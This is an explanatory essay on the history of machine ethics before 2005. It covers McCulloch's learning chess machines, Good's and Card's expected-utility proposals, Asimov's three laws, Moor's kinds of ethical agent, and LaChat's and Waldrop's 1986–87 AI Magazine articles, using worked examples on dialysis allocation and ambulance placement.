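# Machine ethics and artificial morality before 2005

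## What does it mean to give a machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could act on ethical principles or values. Writers usually trace the phrase to the science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop, who used it in 1987, but the idea is older. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described ethical robots in 1952, and over the next half century a few scientists and philosophers asked how a machine might follow moral rules, learn them or reason about them. This early period ends in 2005, when AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium on machine ethics. In *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson call it the first international symposium on the subject.

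Early writers often mixed questions about the people who use computers, the choices a machine makes, and the moral status of the machine itself. A hospital case helps to separate them.

### One hospital program, three questions

The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with three beds, enough for up to 12 patients. Sixty patients needed those places, according to *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* in University of Washington Magazine. The county medical society picked seven people to choose among them: a lawyer, a banker, a labour leader, a housewife, a minister, a government worker and a surgeon. They were unpaid and anonymous, according to the same magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. A Life magazine article that year, which NephJC reproduces, stressed that neither a lottery nor the physicians made the selection.

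Suppose a hospital in the same position gives the committee's work to a computer program. The program takes in each patient's medical file, age and family circumstances, and prints the names of the 12 who will get a place.

One set of questions, which we can call the question of use, concerns the people around this program. May the hospital delegate such a choice at all? Who may read the files, who checks the results, and who answers to the family of a patient left off the list?

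The question of conduct is on what grounds the program should prefer one patient on the list to another, and how a programmer can state those grounds exactly enough for a computer to apply them.

The question of standing is whether the program can do wrong or be wronged. Could the family blame the program itself, as they might blame a committee member? Would the hospital wrong the program by erasing it?

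Whether a machine can make ethical decisions well, whether it should be allowed to make them, and whether it can be held responsible for them are separate questions. A hospital might have a program that selects patients fairly and still not let it decide, because the hospital thinks people should make such choices. Moor makes this distinction in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* with the example of a robot that may be quite competent to choose someone's next meal, though that person may still reasonably prefer to choose it. Fair selections also do not show that the program can be blamed or thanked for them.

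The distinction between use and conduct matters most when a machine works unattended. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers, with a robotic one that moves around the room by itself. The person steering the ordinary cleaner can keep it from doing damage. Supervising the robotic cleaner in the same way would remove the benefit of having it, so any restraint it needs has to be built into its design.

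### Computer ethics, a discipline about people

By the mid-1980s the ethics of using computers had become a discipline of its own. In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University, noticed that the cases in his course often became more complicated when computers were involved. He proposed a new branch of applied ethics, which he called computer ethics, for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* recounts. Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, recalled that he found it hard at first to convince anyone that the name was not an oxymoron. Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, calls 1985 a watershed year for the subject. Deborah Johnson, a former colleague of Maner's, published the first major textbook that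 year, and the philosopher James Moor published an essay that soon became a classic. Johnson and Maner disagreed about whether computers create wholly new moral problems or new versions of old ones. In either case, the problems they considered, such as privacy, the ownership of software and the duties of computer professionals, were problems for human beings.

Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* helps to explain why. Moor argues that the typical problem begins with a "policy vacuum", in which computers let people do something new, no adequate policy covers it, and somebody has to work one out. On this view, a program carries out choices that people have made, including some they did not notice making. Moor compares writing a program to building a house from a specification that leaves many details open. The programmer fills in those details and makes value judgments in doing so. His example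 is SABRE, American Airlines' reservation service, which sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. The dialysis program could hide values in the same way. Its programmer has to decide whether to list two patients with equal scores by age or by date of application, and a doctor reading the printed names would not see that decision.

Moor came closest to asking how a machine should act when he discussed military computers that help people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But he asked what policy people should have about trusting calculations they cannot inspect, not what principles the computer should use to reach its result.

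### Asimov's three laws

Fiction had taken up the question of conduct more than forty years earlier. Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. In 1940 he and his editor, John W. Campbell, formulated three rules for robots, and Asimov first published them in 1942 in the story "Runaround". Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reprints the original wording, which comes to this:

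1. **First Law.** A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. **Second Law.** A robot must obey the orders that people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. **Third Law.** A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two laws.

The laws are ranked by their exceptions, since each law after the First applies only when it does not conflict with a higher one. As worded, they do not allow weighing. An order cannot override the First Law, however urgent it is, and the robot's survival cannot override an order, even if the robot was expensive.

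If the dialysis program followed these laws, it would refuse an administrator's order to cut off a patient who would die without treatment, because the First Law overrides the Second. It would obey an order to delete itself, because the Second Law overrides the Third, unless its deletion would let a patient come to harm, which the First Law forbids. In the stories, engineers build the laws into the robots' "positronic brains", so the robots are physically unable to break them.

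The ranking cannot settle a conflict within a single law, which is what scarcity produces. With 60 patients and 12 places, 48 people go without treatment whichever names the program prints. The First Law forbids letting any of them come to harm, so it rules out every possible list, as well as printing no list. The laws contain no principle for choosing between people. Moor raises a different problem with the clause about inaction, which is that a robot that applied it thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or interfere with its owner's plans because they involved some risk.

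Asimov had no reason to repair such gaps. He wrote that he was relieved the laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots, and Clarke regards them as primarily a literary device. Yet nearly every early author on the subject starts from them, partly because engineers knew the stories. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. The laws also look like something a programmer could use, since there are only three and they are ranked by priority.

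### Consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics

A fuller answer to the question of conduct requires moral philosophy, but philosophers do not agree on a single theory. Most of the theories early authors drew on belong to one of three families.

Consequentialists hold that acts are right or wrong because of their results. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of this view, counts everyone's well-being equally. According to Maner, utilitarians usually predict the consequences of each available act and call an act good if it produces more good than bad.

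Deontologists hold that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. If the hospital has promised a patient a place, the promise is a moral reason to give the patient that place, even when breaking it would save more years of life.

Virtue ethicists hold that ethics is primarily about character, which people form through practice. They would ask how a fair and compassionate member of the Seattle committee would choose, and they would not expect anyone to become fair and compassionate by memorising a rule.

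The theories can disagree about a single name on the list. The last place might be between a man of 60, to whom the hospital promised it a month ago, and a woman of 30, who would gain twenty more years of life from it than he would. A utilitarian program would pick the woman, unless the damage that broken promises do to patients' trust outweighs the extra years of life. A program with a strict rule about keeping promises would pick the man. A virtue ethicist would want to know more about how the promise was made and what an honest administrator would now say to each patient.

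They also set the programmer different tasks. The utilitarian's computation is easy. If the benefit to one patient does not depend on who else gets treatment, the program can rank all 60 patients by expected benefit and take the top 12, without comparing the roughly 1.4 trillion possible groups of 12. Measuring the benefit is harder. Somebody has to predict how long each patient would live with and without dialysis, and decide whether a year in poor health counts as much as a year in good health, or whether a parent's survival counts for more because children depend on it.

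A deontological program needs less prediction, but it has to recognise which duties a case involves and what to do when they conflict. Asimov's fixed ranking is one solution. His laws are deontological in form, but a robot cannot obey the ban on harm through inaction without estimating what will happen if it does nothing. The British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed several duties, any of which may yield to another in a particular case. This seems closer to how people reason about promises and emergencies, but it is harder to program because Ross gave no principle for deciding which duty prevails. Anderson and Anderson report the suggestion that a machine might learn such a principle by generalising from cases where people are confident of the answer.

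A programmer who accepts virtue ethics has to find a way for a machine to learn good conduct by practice, through examples and correction, because the theory provides no formula or list of duties to program.

Anderson and Anderson see this pressure to be exact as one of the attractions of the work. A program cannot contain a vague instruction, so ethicists who help write one must state their views more precisely than they may be used to. That seems right for utilitarians and followers of Ross, but it is less clear that a virtue ethicist would consider exactness an improvement.

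### How much ethics is in the machine?

The phrase "ethical machine" can mean something quite modest. Moor, who in 1985 had written about policies for people, later sorted machines by the part that ethics plays in them. An *ethical impact agent* is one whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it, such as a computer that merely stores the hospital's waiting list. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, as when a dialysis machine sounds an alarm if there is a problem with the patient's blood supply. An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles, applies them to varied situations and finds reasonable resolutions when they conflict. The allotment program belongs in this group if it picks patients by applying such principles to their files. A *full ethical agent*, such as a normal adult human, makes ethical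 judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things).

Moor recommends that builders aim for explicit ethical agents, and argues that they can do so without first settling whether a machine could be a full ethical agent. He points out that a chess program has no awareness of what it is doing, yet plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. This is a good reason to consider how a machine acts separately from whether it is a full ethical agent. The comparison is less useful for judging whether the machine's ethics is any good, because people don't agree on what makes a dialysis list right in the way chess players agree on what counts as winning. Moor accepts that people often disagree about ethical answers, so he would judge a robot mainly by comparing the justifications it could give with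 those of good human decision-makers.

The question of moral standing hardly arose for earlier machines. Hall observes in *Ethics for Machines* that people have always been the only moral agents, and have never thought that they had moral duties to their machines or that their machines had any to them. Asimov's laws depart from this tradition by requiring robots to keep people safe and obey them, but they still place no duty on people towards robots. The Third Law protects a robot only until somebody orders its destruction.

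Susan Leigh Anderson, whose position Anderson and Anderson summarise, thinks a builder must eventually decide whether a machine's own interests matter morally. A machine needs that answer to guide its own behaviour by moral principles, but a program that only advises people on how to treat other people can work without it. This is one of her reasons for building ethical advisers before autonomous moral machines. She would also keep machines from acting on their own in any area where people still dispute the right answer. Under that rule, the dialysis program could recommend 12 names, but a human committee would still have to choose.

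## Who described ethical machines before 1987?

Warren McCulloch described an ethical machine in 1952, and the British statistician I. J. Good described one in 1982. McCulloch's machine learns how to behave by playing games with others, while Good's works out an ethical theory from examples of behaviour that people have called ethical. Neither man expected a programmer to write the machine's ethics beforehand as a list of laws.

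McCulloch was already known for a 1943 paper with Walter Pitts on the logic of nerve cells. In *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, Kay credits that paper with laying a foundation for computer science, artificial intelligence and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCulloch read *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* at a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York in September 1952, and the journal *Acta Biotheoretica* published it in 1956.

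He began by telling his audience that questions of good and evil lie outside science, and that a scientist can only observe the choices organisms and machines make and look for their causes. He used "ethics" to mean the behaviour that develops when individuals associate with one another and that serves the ends their association creates. On this definition, two chess players who keep to the rules so they can go on playing are behaving ethically.

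### How a machine could learn the rules of chess

McCulloch started from negative feedback. The governor on a steam engine lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly, so the engine keeps returning to its set speed. The governor needs only information about the result of its last adjustment. Some feedback loops stay inside an animal's body, while others pass through the world, as when a hungry animal moves towards food and corrects its course on the way. McCulloch called the second kind appetitive, because they give an animal or a machine a goal outside itself.

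McCulloch looked for the origin of ethics in cases where such a loop passes through another creature with its own goals, so that each has to take account of the other. This applies even to a machine whose only goal is to use others. He admitted that this falls short of Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids treating people merely as means, but he thought it might support "an ethic of enlightened selfishness".

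McCulloch's example is a group of chess machines, half a dozen or perhaps a hundred, which play one another by sending and receiving signals. Each has two built-in feedbacks: a desire to play, which makes it send out a call until it finds a free opponent, and a desire to win once the game has started. A machine that has the rules can learn to play well by trial and error. Failure disrupts its internal state, while success leaves it unchanged, and the machine records which conduct led to which result. Its first moves are almost random, but it avoids most of its errors afterwards. McCulloch quoted an estimate that it would need to store about 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte.

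The same circuits and memory can also learn the rules of chess if opponents refuse to play with a machine that breaks them. Suppose a machine that hasn't been given the rule for bishops moves one straight down the board, and its opponent quits. The move counts as a failure because it ended the game, so the machine becomes less likely to repeat it. After enough of these interruptions, the machine will mostly make legal moves.

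McCulloch added that he had given the machine more than it needs. If opponents also quit when a beginner makes too many losing moves, a machine with only the desire to play will discover what winning is and aim at it. He did not discuss how the machine would then tell whether an opponent left because a move was illegal or because the play was poor. It would have to distinguish wrongdoing from incompetence using only opponents' departures. Their pattern might help, since an illegal move ends the game every time, while a poor move does so only after several others.

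McCulloch described this machine but did not report building one. The game-playing programs of the following decade were less ambitious. Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM improved with experience, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener explains in *God and Golem, Inc.* that programs of this sort chose only among legal moves. They learned to rate those moves, but their programmers supplied the rules of the game.

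### Ethical, moral and virtuous machines

McCulloch classified machines by how they come to follow the rules of a game. An *ethical* machine infers the rules by playing. A *moral* machine has them in its program, and he compared it to a person whose religion comes from revelation or tradition. A *virtuous* machine has its parts connected so that it can play only by the rules, as Asimov's robots can act only within their laws. All three may play equally well. McCulloch called only the ethical machine free, because its makers have neither told it what it ought to do nor made it unable to misbehave.

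McCulloch's vocabulary can mislead a reader who knows moral philosophy. He used "ethical" for the machine that learns through practice, as virtue ethicists say people do, and "virtuous" for the one that never had to learn anything about conduct.

The ethical machine's advantage is that it can join a group that plays Go or checkers and learn that game instead, whereas a moral machine would need a new program and a virtuous machine would need new wiring. McCulloch thought that human beings combine all three. Some of our behaviour is natural to us as mammals, because survival depends on immediate action. Families and teachers instil much more. People become ethical, in his sense, only to the extent that a changing society forces them to keep adjusting.

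The ethical machine's flexibility leaves it uncertain about the rules. Chess players move one piece at a time, except when they castle, moving the king two squares towards a rook and placing the rook on the king's other side. A machine that has seen only ordinary moves will have concluded that the rules forbid moving two pieces at once. McCulloch wrote that the machine will "suffer consternation" the first time its opponent castles.

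A single castling is enough to refute the machine's rule, which even thousands of ordinary moves could not have proved. The machine would then have to find a better rule by trying possibilities and seeing when its opponents quit. Perhaps players may move any two pieces when they like, or only a king and a rook, or only a king and a rook that have not yet moved. McCulloch compared the machine's position to that of scientists, who act on a hypothesis once it is probable enough but never know it for certain.

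McCulloch accepted that the machine would treat consistent cheating as one of the rules. If its opponent moved a knight twice in one turn whenever he was losing, the move would break a pattern the machine had found, as castling does, and would keep happening. The machine would have the same sort of evidence for both moves, so it could not tell that one was cheating. A moral machine could, because its copy of the rules does not depend on what its opponent does. McCulloch remarked that politicians know this phenomenon too, and thought the weakness was probably one of the drawbacks of realism.

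### Preferences that go round in a circle

A programmer who avoids this weakness by giving the machine its values in advance has to decide which value gives way when two conflict. In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, McCulloch had argued in 1945 that values cannot always be ranked by importance, though most people suppose they can.

He had in mind a person or animal that chooses A when the options are A and B, chooses B when they are B and C, and yet chooses C when they are A and C, and does so consistently. Suppose that each option had a value, written v. The choices would then require:

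v(A) > v(B), v(B) > v(C) and v(C) > v(A)

The first two imply that v(A) is greater than v(C), which contradicts the third, so no set of numbers fits the choices. There is also no best option, because whichever of the three the chooser has, it would prefer another.

McCulloch gave only brief evidence that such choosers exist. He said he had encountered circular preferences in experiments on aesthetics, when he compared rectangles divided into two, three and five equal parts. He also reported that male rats deprived of food and sex prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding an electric shock, and avoiding a shock to food. He gave no figures for either case and named no study of the rats.

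His argument that a nervous system *could* work this way is stronger. It needs three circuits, one for each act, with A's circuit inhibiting B's and B's inhibiting C's. If A's also inhibits C's, the animal ranks the three acts, but if C's inhibits A's instead, its preferences form a circle. McCulloch called the circular arrangement a heterarchy and showed that six nerve cells are enough to produce it. He saw no reason to expect either arrangement to help an animal survive better than the other. Arbib, in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, points out that the dictionary defines "heterarchy" as rule by an alien, but that McCulloch's use caught on in cybernetics.

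McCulloch wrote in *Finality and Form in Nervous Activity* that circular preferences had destroyed the hope of utilitarians for a common measure of value. A utilitarian could reply that such preferences are a mistake. Somebody who has A but prefers C would pay a little to exchange them, then pay again to exchange C for B and again to exchange B for A, and would end up with the original option and less money. This is a good reason not to have circular preferences, but it does not show that people lack them. If they do have them, a machine that tries to learn a scale of values from their choices will sometimes be looking for a scale that does not exist.

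### Good and expected utility

McCulloch's machine plays to win, and he did not ask whether winning was the right goal. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He wrote that a machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

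In 1974, the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi published an article on whether robots can be moral at all. Good's "Ethical Machines" (1982) considers what an ethical machine should aim at. It is a chapter in *Machine Intelligence 10* (edited by Hayes, Michie and Pao), the proceedings of a workshop held in Cleveland in November 1981.

Good held that obedience is not enough to make a machine ethical. A machine that does whatever people tell it will carry out a cruel order as readily as a kind one, and it needs some other guide when nobody has given an order. One candidate is the principle of maximising expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

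EU(a) = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ

The principle tells the machine to choose the act for which this sum is greatest.

Wilfred Card, a professor at the University of Glasgow who had worked with Good, applied the same principle to medicine. Card (1975), in *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part Two*, a filmed lecture for doctors, describes a blind patient whom a dangerous operation could cure. The operation ends in either perfect vision or death. Card gives death a utility of 0 and perfect health a utility of 1. To find a number for blindness, he asked a group of neurosurgeons for the highest risk of death they would accept in exchange for the chance to see again. Their average answer was 18 per cent. At that risk the operation and permanent blindness are equally good, so the utility of blindness is:

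0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 1 = 0.82

A program can use this number to advise on other cases. If the operation kills 10 per cent of patients, its expected utility is 0.90, which is higher than 0.82, so the program recommends it. If it kills 25 per cent, its expected utility is 0.75, so the program recommends staying blind. Card would also subtract the pain, danger and expense of each treatment.

Maximising expected utility is not in itself ethical, since a burglar can do it by counting only his own utility. To be utilitarian, a machine has to add up the utilities of everyone its act affects.

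### Whose utilities, and on what scale?

Good recognised that this addition is difficult. The technical reason is that a person's choices between risky options do not determine the zero point or the unit of that person's utilities. Suppose a new clinic raises Ann's utility by 0.2 and lowers Bill's by 0.1, so the total goes up. Bill would make the same choices if we multiplied all his utilities by three, but the clinic would then lower his utility by 0.3, and the total would go down. Card's scale avoids this by fixing death at 0 and perfect health at 1 for everyone. That may be fair to people, but it is a moral decision that no observation of Ann's and Bill's choices could confirm.

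Somebody also has to supply the numbers. Card initially thought the patient should do it, since only the patient experiences the illness. But patients often lack information, so he would let a doctor make the estimate, taking into account the attitudes of the patient and the family. Boyd and colleagues (1990), in *Whose utilities for decision analysis?*, found that patients, doctors and healthy people assigned different utilities to living with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties. When they compared surgery that leaves a colostomy with radiotherapy that does not, these differences substantially changed the expected value of the treatments.

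Doctors also differ from one another. Card asked gastroenterologists to compare life with an ileostomy, a similar opening from the small intestine, with the loss of a thumb or an index finger. Each doctor's scores correlated encouragingly with the average of the others, but some doctors gave higher scores overall or spread them more widely. They agreed fairly well about which conditions were worse but less well about how bad each one was, and adding up utilities requires agreement about the latter.

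McCulloch gave an example of what can go wrong when a group counts people's preferences but ignores their strength, as in an election. Three people sit in a circle, with Bill on Ann's right, Cora on Bill's right and Ann on Cora's right. Each would most like to be elected, then to see the neighbour on the right elected, then the neighbour on the left. If only Ann and Bill stand, Cora votes for Ann, who wins by two votes to one. Bill beats Cora with Ann's vote, and Cora beats Ann with Bill's. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

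### Learning values from what people do

Doctors rarely state their values as numbers, but Card and Good thought that these values might be inferred from doctors' behaviour. In 1970 they published a method for estimating these implicit utilities by running the calculation of expected utility backwards. Suppose that a doctor advises blind patients to have an operation when the risk of death is 10 per cent and advises against it when the risk is 25 per cent. If the doctor is maximising expected utility, and death is worth 0 and life with sight is worth 1, then life with blindness must be worth between 0.75 and 0.90. Further decisions can narrow this range.

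Card defended this approach in his lecture. He called the problem of assigning a number to a state of health formidable and unsolved. He said the only general principle was to treat utilities as whatever makes doctors' actions consistent, which we can infer only by watching how doctors behave in real or simulated situations.

Card did some of this with wagers. He described a married 38-year-old area manager who has to drive for work and has damaged his eyes in a car accident. He then listed eight possible states of the man's vision, from complete blindness to perfect sight. Subjects considered three states at a time and said how large a risk of worse vision they would accept for a given chance of better vision. For every subject, utility rose linearly with the logarithm of visual acuity, though the slope differed between subjects.

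Card concluded that each subject was broadly consistent. This counts somewhat against McCulloch, but the test was easy, because the eight states differ only in how well the man can see, and nobody is likely to prefer worse sight to better. Circular preferences are more plausible where the options differ in kind, as food and safety did for the rats. Card said that real illness has many dimensions, while visual acuity has only one.

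Card wanted to apply the same reasoning to a whole health service. The dialysis unit he looked at spent over £5,000 to start a patient on treatment at home, with running costs of £4,500. Allowing for the patient's chances of surviving from year to year, the highest estimate of the total cost in present money was more than £50,000. He suggested comparing such figures with the cost of saving lives in other ways. If the figures were coherent, one might infer a notional value for a human life from what people already spend.

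Good proposed giving an ethical machine many examples of conduct that other people had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics. The machine would use this material to formulate one or more consistent ethical theories, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations.

Suppose people praise a doctor who tells a frightened patient the truth, and also praise a woman who lies to a gang about where her neighbour is hiding. A theory that forbids all lies fits only the first example. A theory that permits lying to prevent serious violence fits both, and the machine could apply it to a case that nobody has discussed. But a theory that permits lying to any gang member also fits both. As with castling, many rules fit the same examples, so the machine needs more examples or some preference among theories to choose between them. The discussions of ethics could help because they contain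 people's reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Does the machine copy our faults?

The obvious objection to both proposals is that people often behave badly, so a machine that learns from their conduct will learn to behave badly too. McCulloch conceded this when he wrote about cheating. The objection did little damage to his account because he was trying to explain how rules of conduct arise in a society, and a society of consistent cheats does have rules. It is much more serious for anyone who wants to build a machine that behaves well.

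It also applies to the doctors, in a more technical form. Suppose that the operation kills 10 per cent of patients, but a doctor wrongly believes that it kills 25 per cent and advises a blind patient against it. An observer who knows the true figure will infer from this advice that the doctor gives blindness a utility above 0.90, when the doctor is committed only to a value above 0.75. A program built on this inference would treat the doctor's mistake about the risk as a value judgment, and would advise against operations that the doctor, correctly informed, might have recommended. Such mistakes are probably common, since Card thought that people are bad at calculating probabilities and tend to underestimate how strongly the evidence points one way.

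Good has a better answer than McCulloch. His machine learns from conduct that other people have *called* ethical, so it would not adopt cheating merely because cheating is common. The players who lost to the double knight move would complain, and their complaints would be part of the evidence. The demand for consistency also helps. If a society declares equal rights for all people but praises those who return runaway slaves to their owners, no consistent theory can accept both, and the machine would have to detect the conflict.

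But the machine cannot decide from consistency alone which of the two to give up. It could reject slavery or conclude that equal rights belong only to free people, and the second theory might fit more of the recorded praise. The machine is most likely to copy faults that nearly everyone in a society shares, since hardly anyone there will have called them wrong. Good's machine might produce several theories, including one better than the ethics of the society it learned from, but his proposal does not explain how it would identify that one.

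Later work on machine ethics kept Good's idea of generalising from cases but tried to choose the cases more carefully. Anderson and Anderson, in Scientific American (2010), took theirs from ethically acceptable behaviour. According to the abstract of an interview by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, the couple aim to create ethical agents that do not follow the "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour. Choosing only acceptable cases keeps out cruelty and cheating that everybody recognises. It also gives a good deal of power to whoever decides which cases are acceptable, and the machine will share that person's mistakes.

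## How did the phrase "machine ethics" enter AI Magazine in 1987?

Waldrop used the phrase in the Spring 1987 issue of AI Magazine, which AAAI published for its members. Less than a year earlier, the magazine had printed an article on AI and ethics by Michael LaChat, who taught at the Methodist Theological School in Ohio. LaChat mostly discussed what people might owe an intelligent machine, while Waldrop wrote about the values the machine would act on.

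### Could a machine be a person?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Summer 1986 issue), LaChat complained that AI researchers who discussed ethics usually considered AI's effects on society and seldom considered the machine as the subject of an experiment. He added that philosophers and theologians had said almost nothing about AI. That was a slight exaggeration, since Dan Lloyd had written about how the rights of artificial minds might conflict with human values in "Frankenstein's Children", published the year before.

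LaChat wrote about a *personal* AI, meaning a machine whose intelligence would make it a person. He had taught a course on minds, machines and morals with a mathematician in Minnesota, and most of their students at first denied that anyone could build such a machine. As the course went on, they came to doubt only that anyone would manage something so complicated. LaChat concluded that their original denial had depended on dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the brain. If people have souls that do not need brains, copying the brain will not produce a person.

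He answered the dualist by saying that nobody has evidence of a thought occurring without a brain, a more modest claim than that a thought is nothing more than electrical activity in the brain. He argued that if thinking depends on the brain's machinery, then other machinery that performs the same functions, such as a silicon chip, could in principle support it too.

This addresses the objection about souls, but someone who rejects dualism could still hold that consciousness needs living tissue, as digestion needs a stomach. A computer that models a stomach in perfect detail digests nothing. LaChat assumed that consciousness is more like arithmetic, which a brain and a chip can both do, and he gave little argument for this.

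He expected personality to be harder to copy than the brain's circuits. A person has memories, hopes and plans, which form over years, so a machine might have to grow up as a child does. It might also need emotions and the ability to feel pain.

LaChat proposed using the Turing Test to decide whether the attempt had succeeded. In the test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He accepted conversation as evidence because he thought a person must be able to take part in a language. He was less sure who should ask the questions. An interrogator who knew about computers might trick the machine in ways other people could not, or insult it to see whether it reacted with emotion. The best interrogator might be another computer. The machine might also need to be able to lie, since it might have to invent a life it had never lived. LaChat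 did not think this counted against the test. He mentioned a theory that children discover they have private minds when they first deceive an adult they had thought was all-knowing.

### An experiment on someone who does not yet exist

A machine can take the Turing Test only after somebody has built it. If it passes, its builders have already carried out an experiment that produced a person. LaChat therefore wanted the moral argument to take place before anyone built such a machine, and he took his standards from medicine.

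Since the Nazi atrocities, codes of medical research have given more weight to protecting the subject than to benefiting society. They are strictest about non-therapeutic experiments, which do nothing for the subject's own health. LaChat argued that building a personal AI is non-therapeutic because the machine, unlike a sick patient given a new drug, has no earlier condition to improve. The experiment could count as therapeutic only if conscious life is a benefit compared with no life at all.

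An AI researcher might reply that parents also create people, and nobody makes them follow the rules for medical experiments. LaChat thought the comparison failed for two reasons. People know from long experience what harms an unborn child, such as the mother smoking, but nobody has comparable knowledge about making a conscious machine. He also argued that humans must reproduce for the species to survive, whereas AI is a luxury.

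His point about ignorance is better. Humanity needs children to survive, but it doesn't need any particular couple to have one, and few people think a couple must justify a child on those grounds. But we would probably criticise parents who deliberately conceived a child by a method whose effects nobody could predict.

LaChat compared the machine to Frankenstein's monster, who curses his creator for making him, and treated this complaint as something like a lawsuit for wrongful birth. We usually say an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but this is hard to apply to the monster, who would otherwise not have existed. LaChat suggested that a future child may have a right to be born with the possibility of a healthy existence and without severe pain. If that right exists, a maker can violate it without leaving anyone worse off.

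LaChat concluded that the experiment is immoral on the face of it, though it might become legitimate if the builders could guarantee a sound birth in advance. To work out what that guarantee would require, he consulted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 4 forbids slavery, yet people usually build robots to make them work. Article 13 protects freedom of movement, which might entitle a machine to arms and legs. Article 16 protects the right to found a family, which Frankenstein refused his monster. LaChat also objected to designing a personal AI for a single purpose, which he compared to engineering a baby without arms to make it a great soccer player.

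He then admitted all this was "somewhat silly". Engineers would probably build such machines in layers, and consciousness might emerge before anyone expected it. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because researchers who do not know they are making a person will not apply the safeguards that persons deserve.

### Can a machine be moral?

LaChat's last question was whether an artificial intelligence could be moral. People often object that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, and so lacks free will. LaChat took free will to mean that nobody could predict a person's response even from complete knowledge of the inputs. He thought neither side could prove whether people have free will, and that the answer makes little practical difference except to punishment. If people do have it, it might also emerge in a sufficiently complex machine.

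LaChat thought emotion mattered more. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth had proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the relevant facts, vividly imagines how everyone involved feels, has no personal stake and is free from disturbing passions. A machine without emotions seems well qualified in three of these respects. It could store more facts than a human judge, and it has no personal stake or disturbing passions. But it may be unable to imagine what a defendant feels. LaChat suspected that this was why the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum would not entrust such judgments to machines. LaChat himself saw no reason in principle why engineers could not reproduce empathy too.

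The remaining problem was casuistry, the application of general rules to particular cases. LaChat described an outstanding medical diagnostician who had thought of his method as an intuition he could not analyse. Working with a programmer, and after a lot of prodding, he broke it down into logical steps. Perhaps moral judgment could be broken down in the same way. LaChat started from Ross's duties, which he listed as keeping promises, telling the truth, making reparations, justice, gratitude, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Ross gave them no fixed order, but he held that the duty to avoid harm is generally stricter than the duty to do good.

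LaChat used this to criticize Asimov's First Law, which combines the duty to avoid harm with the duty to do good and ranks neither above the other. A robot that can save one person only by injuring another therefore has no rule to follow, whereas a follower of Ross would at least start with a presumption against the injury. LaChat also asked whether every robot should go to Pakistan to do the most good, an early version of Moor's worry about robots that roam the world preventing harm.

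His objection to the Third Law is less familiar. We praise a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, but we would not blame him for staying where he was. A robot that follows Asimov's laws must sacrifice itself in that situation, so its sacrifice can never be more than its duty. LaChat wondered whether this was a fault, and whether we would want to raise our own children to behave the same way.

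### Waldrop's argument

Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, also mentioned Frankenstein at the start, but as the kind of story Asimov had grown tired of. He quoted Asimov's remark that his robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers", and described the three laws as engineering safeguards. Waldrop started from a different point than LaChat, and his argument for machine ethics does not require anyone to believe that a machine could be a person.

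He argued that intelligent machines will embody "values, assumptions, and purposes", whether or not their programmers intend them to. As the machines become more intelligent, thinking explicitly about those values becomes more important. He therefore suggested that people might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws.

A program for placing ambulances shows how a value can get into a machine unnoticed. Suppose that a town makes 90 emergency calls a week and waits 10 minutes for each ambulance, while a remote village makes 10 calls and waits 30 minutes. The service buys one more ambulance. In the town it would cut the wait to 8 minutes, and in the village to 15. The average wait over all 100 calls would then be:

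- **Ambulance in the town:** (90 × 8 + 10 × 30) / 100 = 10.2 minutes
- **Ambulance in the village:** (90 × 10 + 10 × 15) / 100 = 10.5 minutes

A program that minimises the average wait sends the ambulance to the town, while one that minimises the longest wait sends it to the village. By choosing the average, the programmer decided how much the villagers' half-hour wait should count against a small gain for many more people, though the programmer may have thought of this as a technical decision.

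Moor had made a similar point two years earlier about the values hidden in an airline's reservation program. But Moor wanted people to develop better policies for using computers, while Waldrop wanted an ethics for the machines. Waldrop's premise does not quite show that machines need one. The ambulance service could choose a better formula, and the program would apply it without any ethical concepts of its own. Waldrop's case is stronger for machines intelligent enough to handle situations their programmers did not foresee, because nobody will have written a formula for those.

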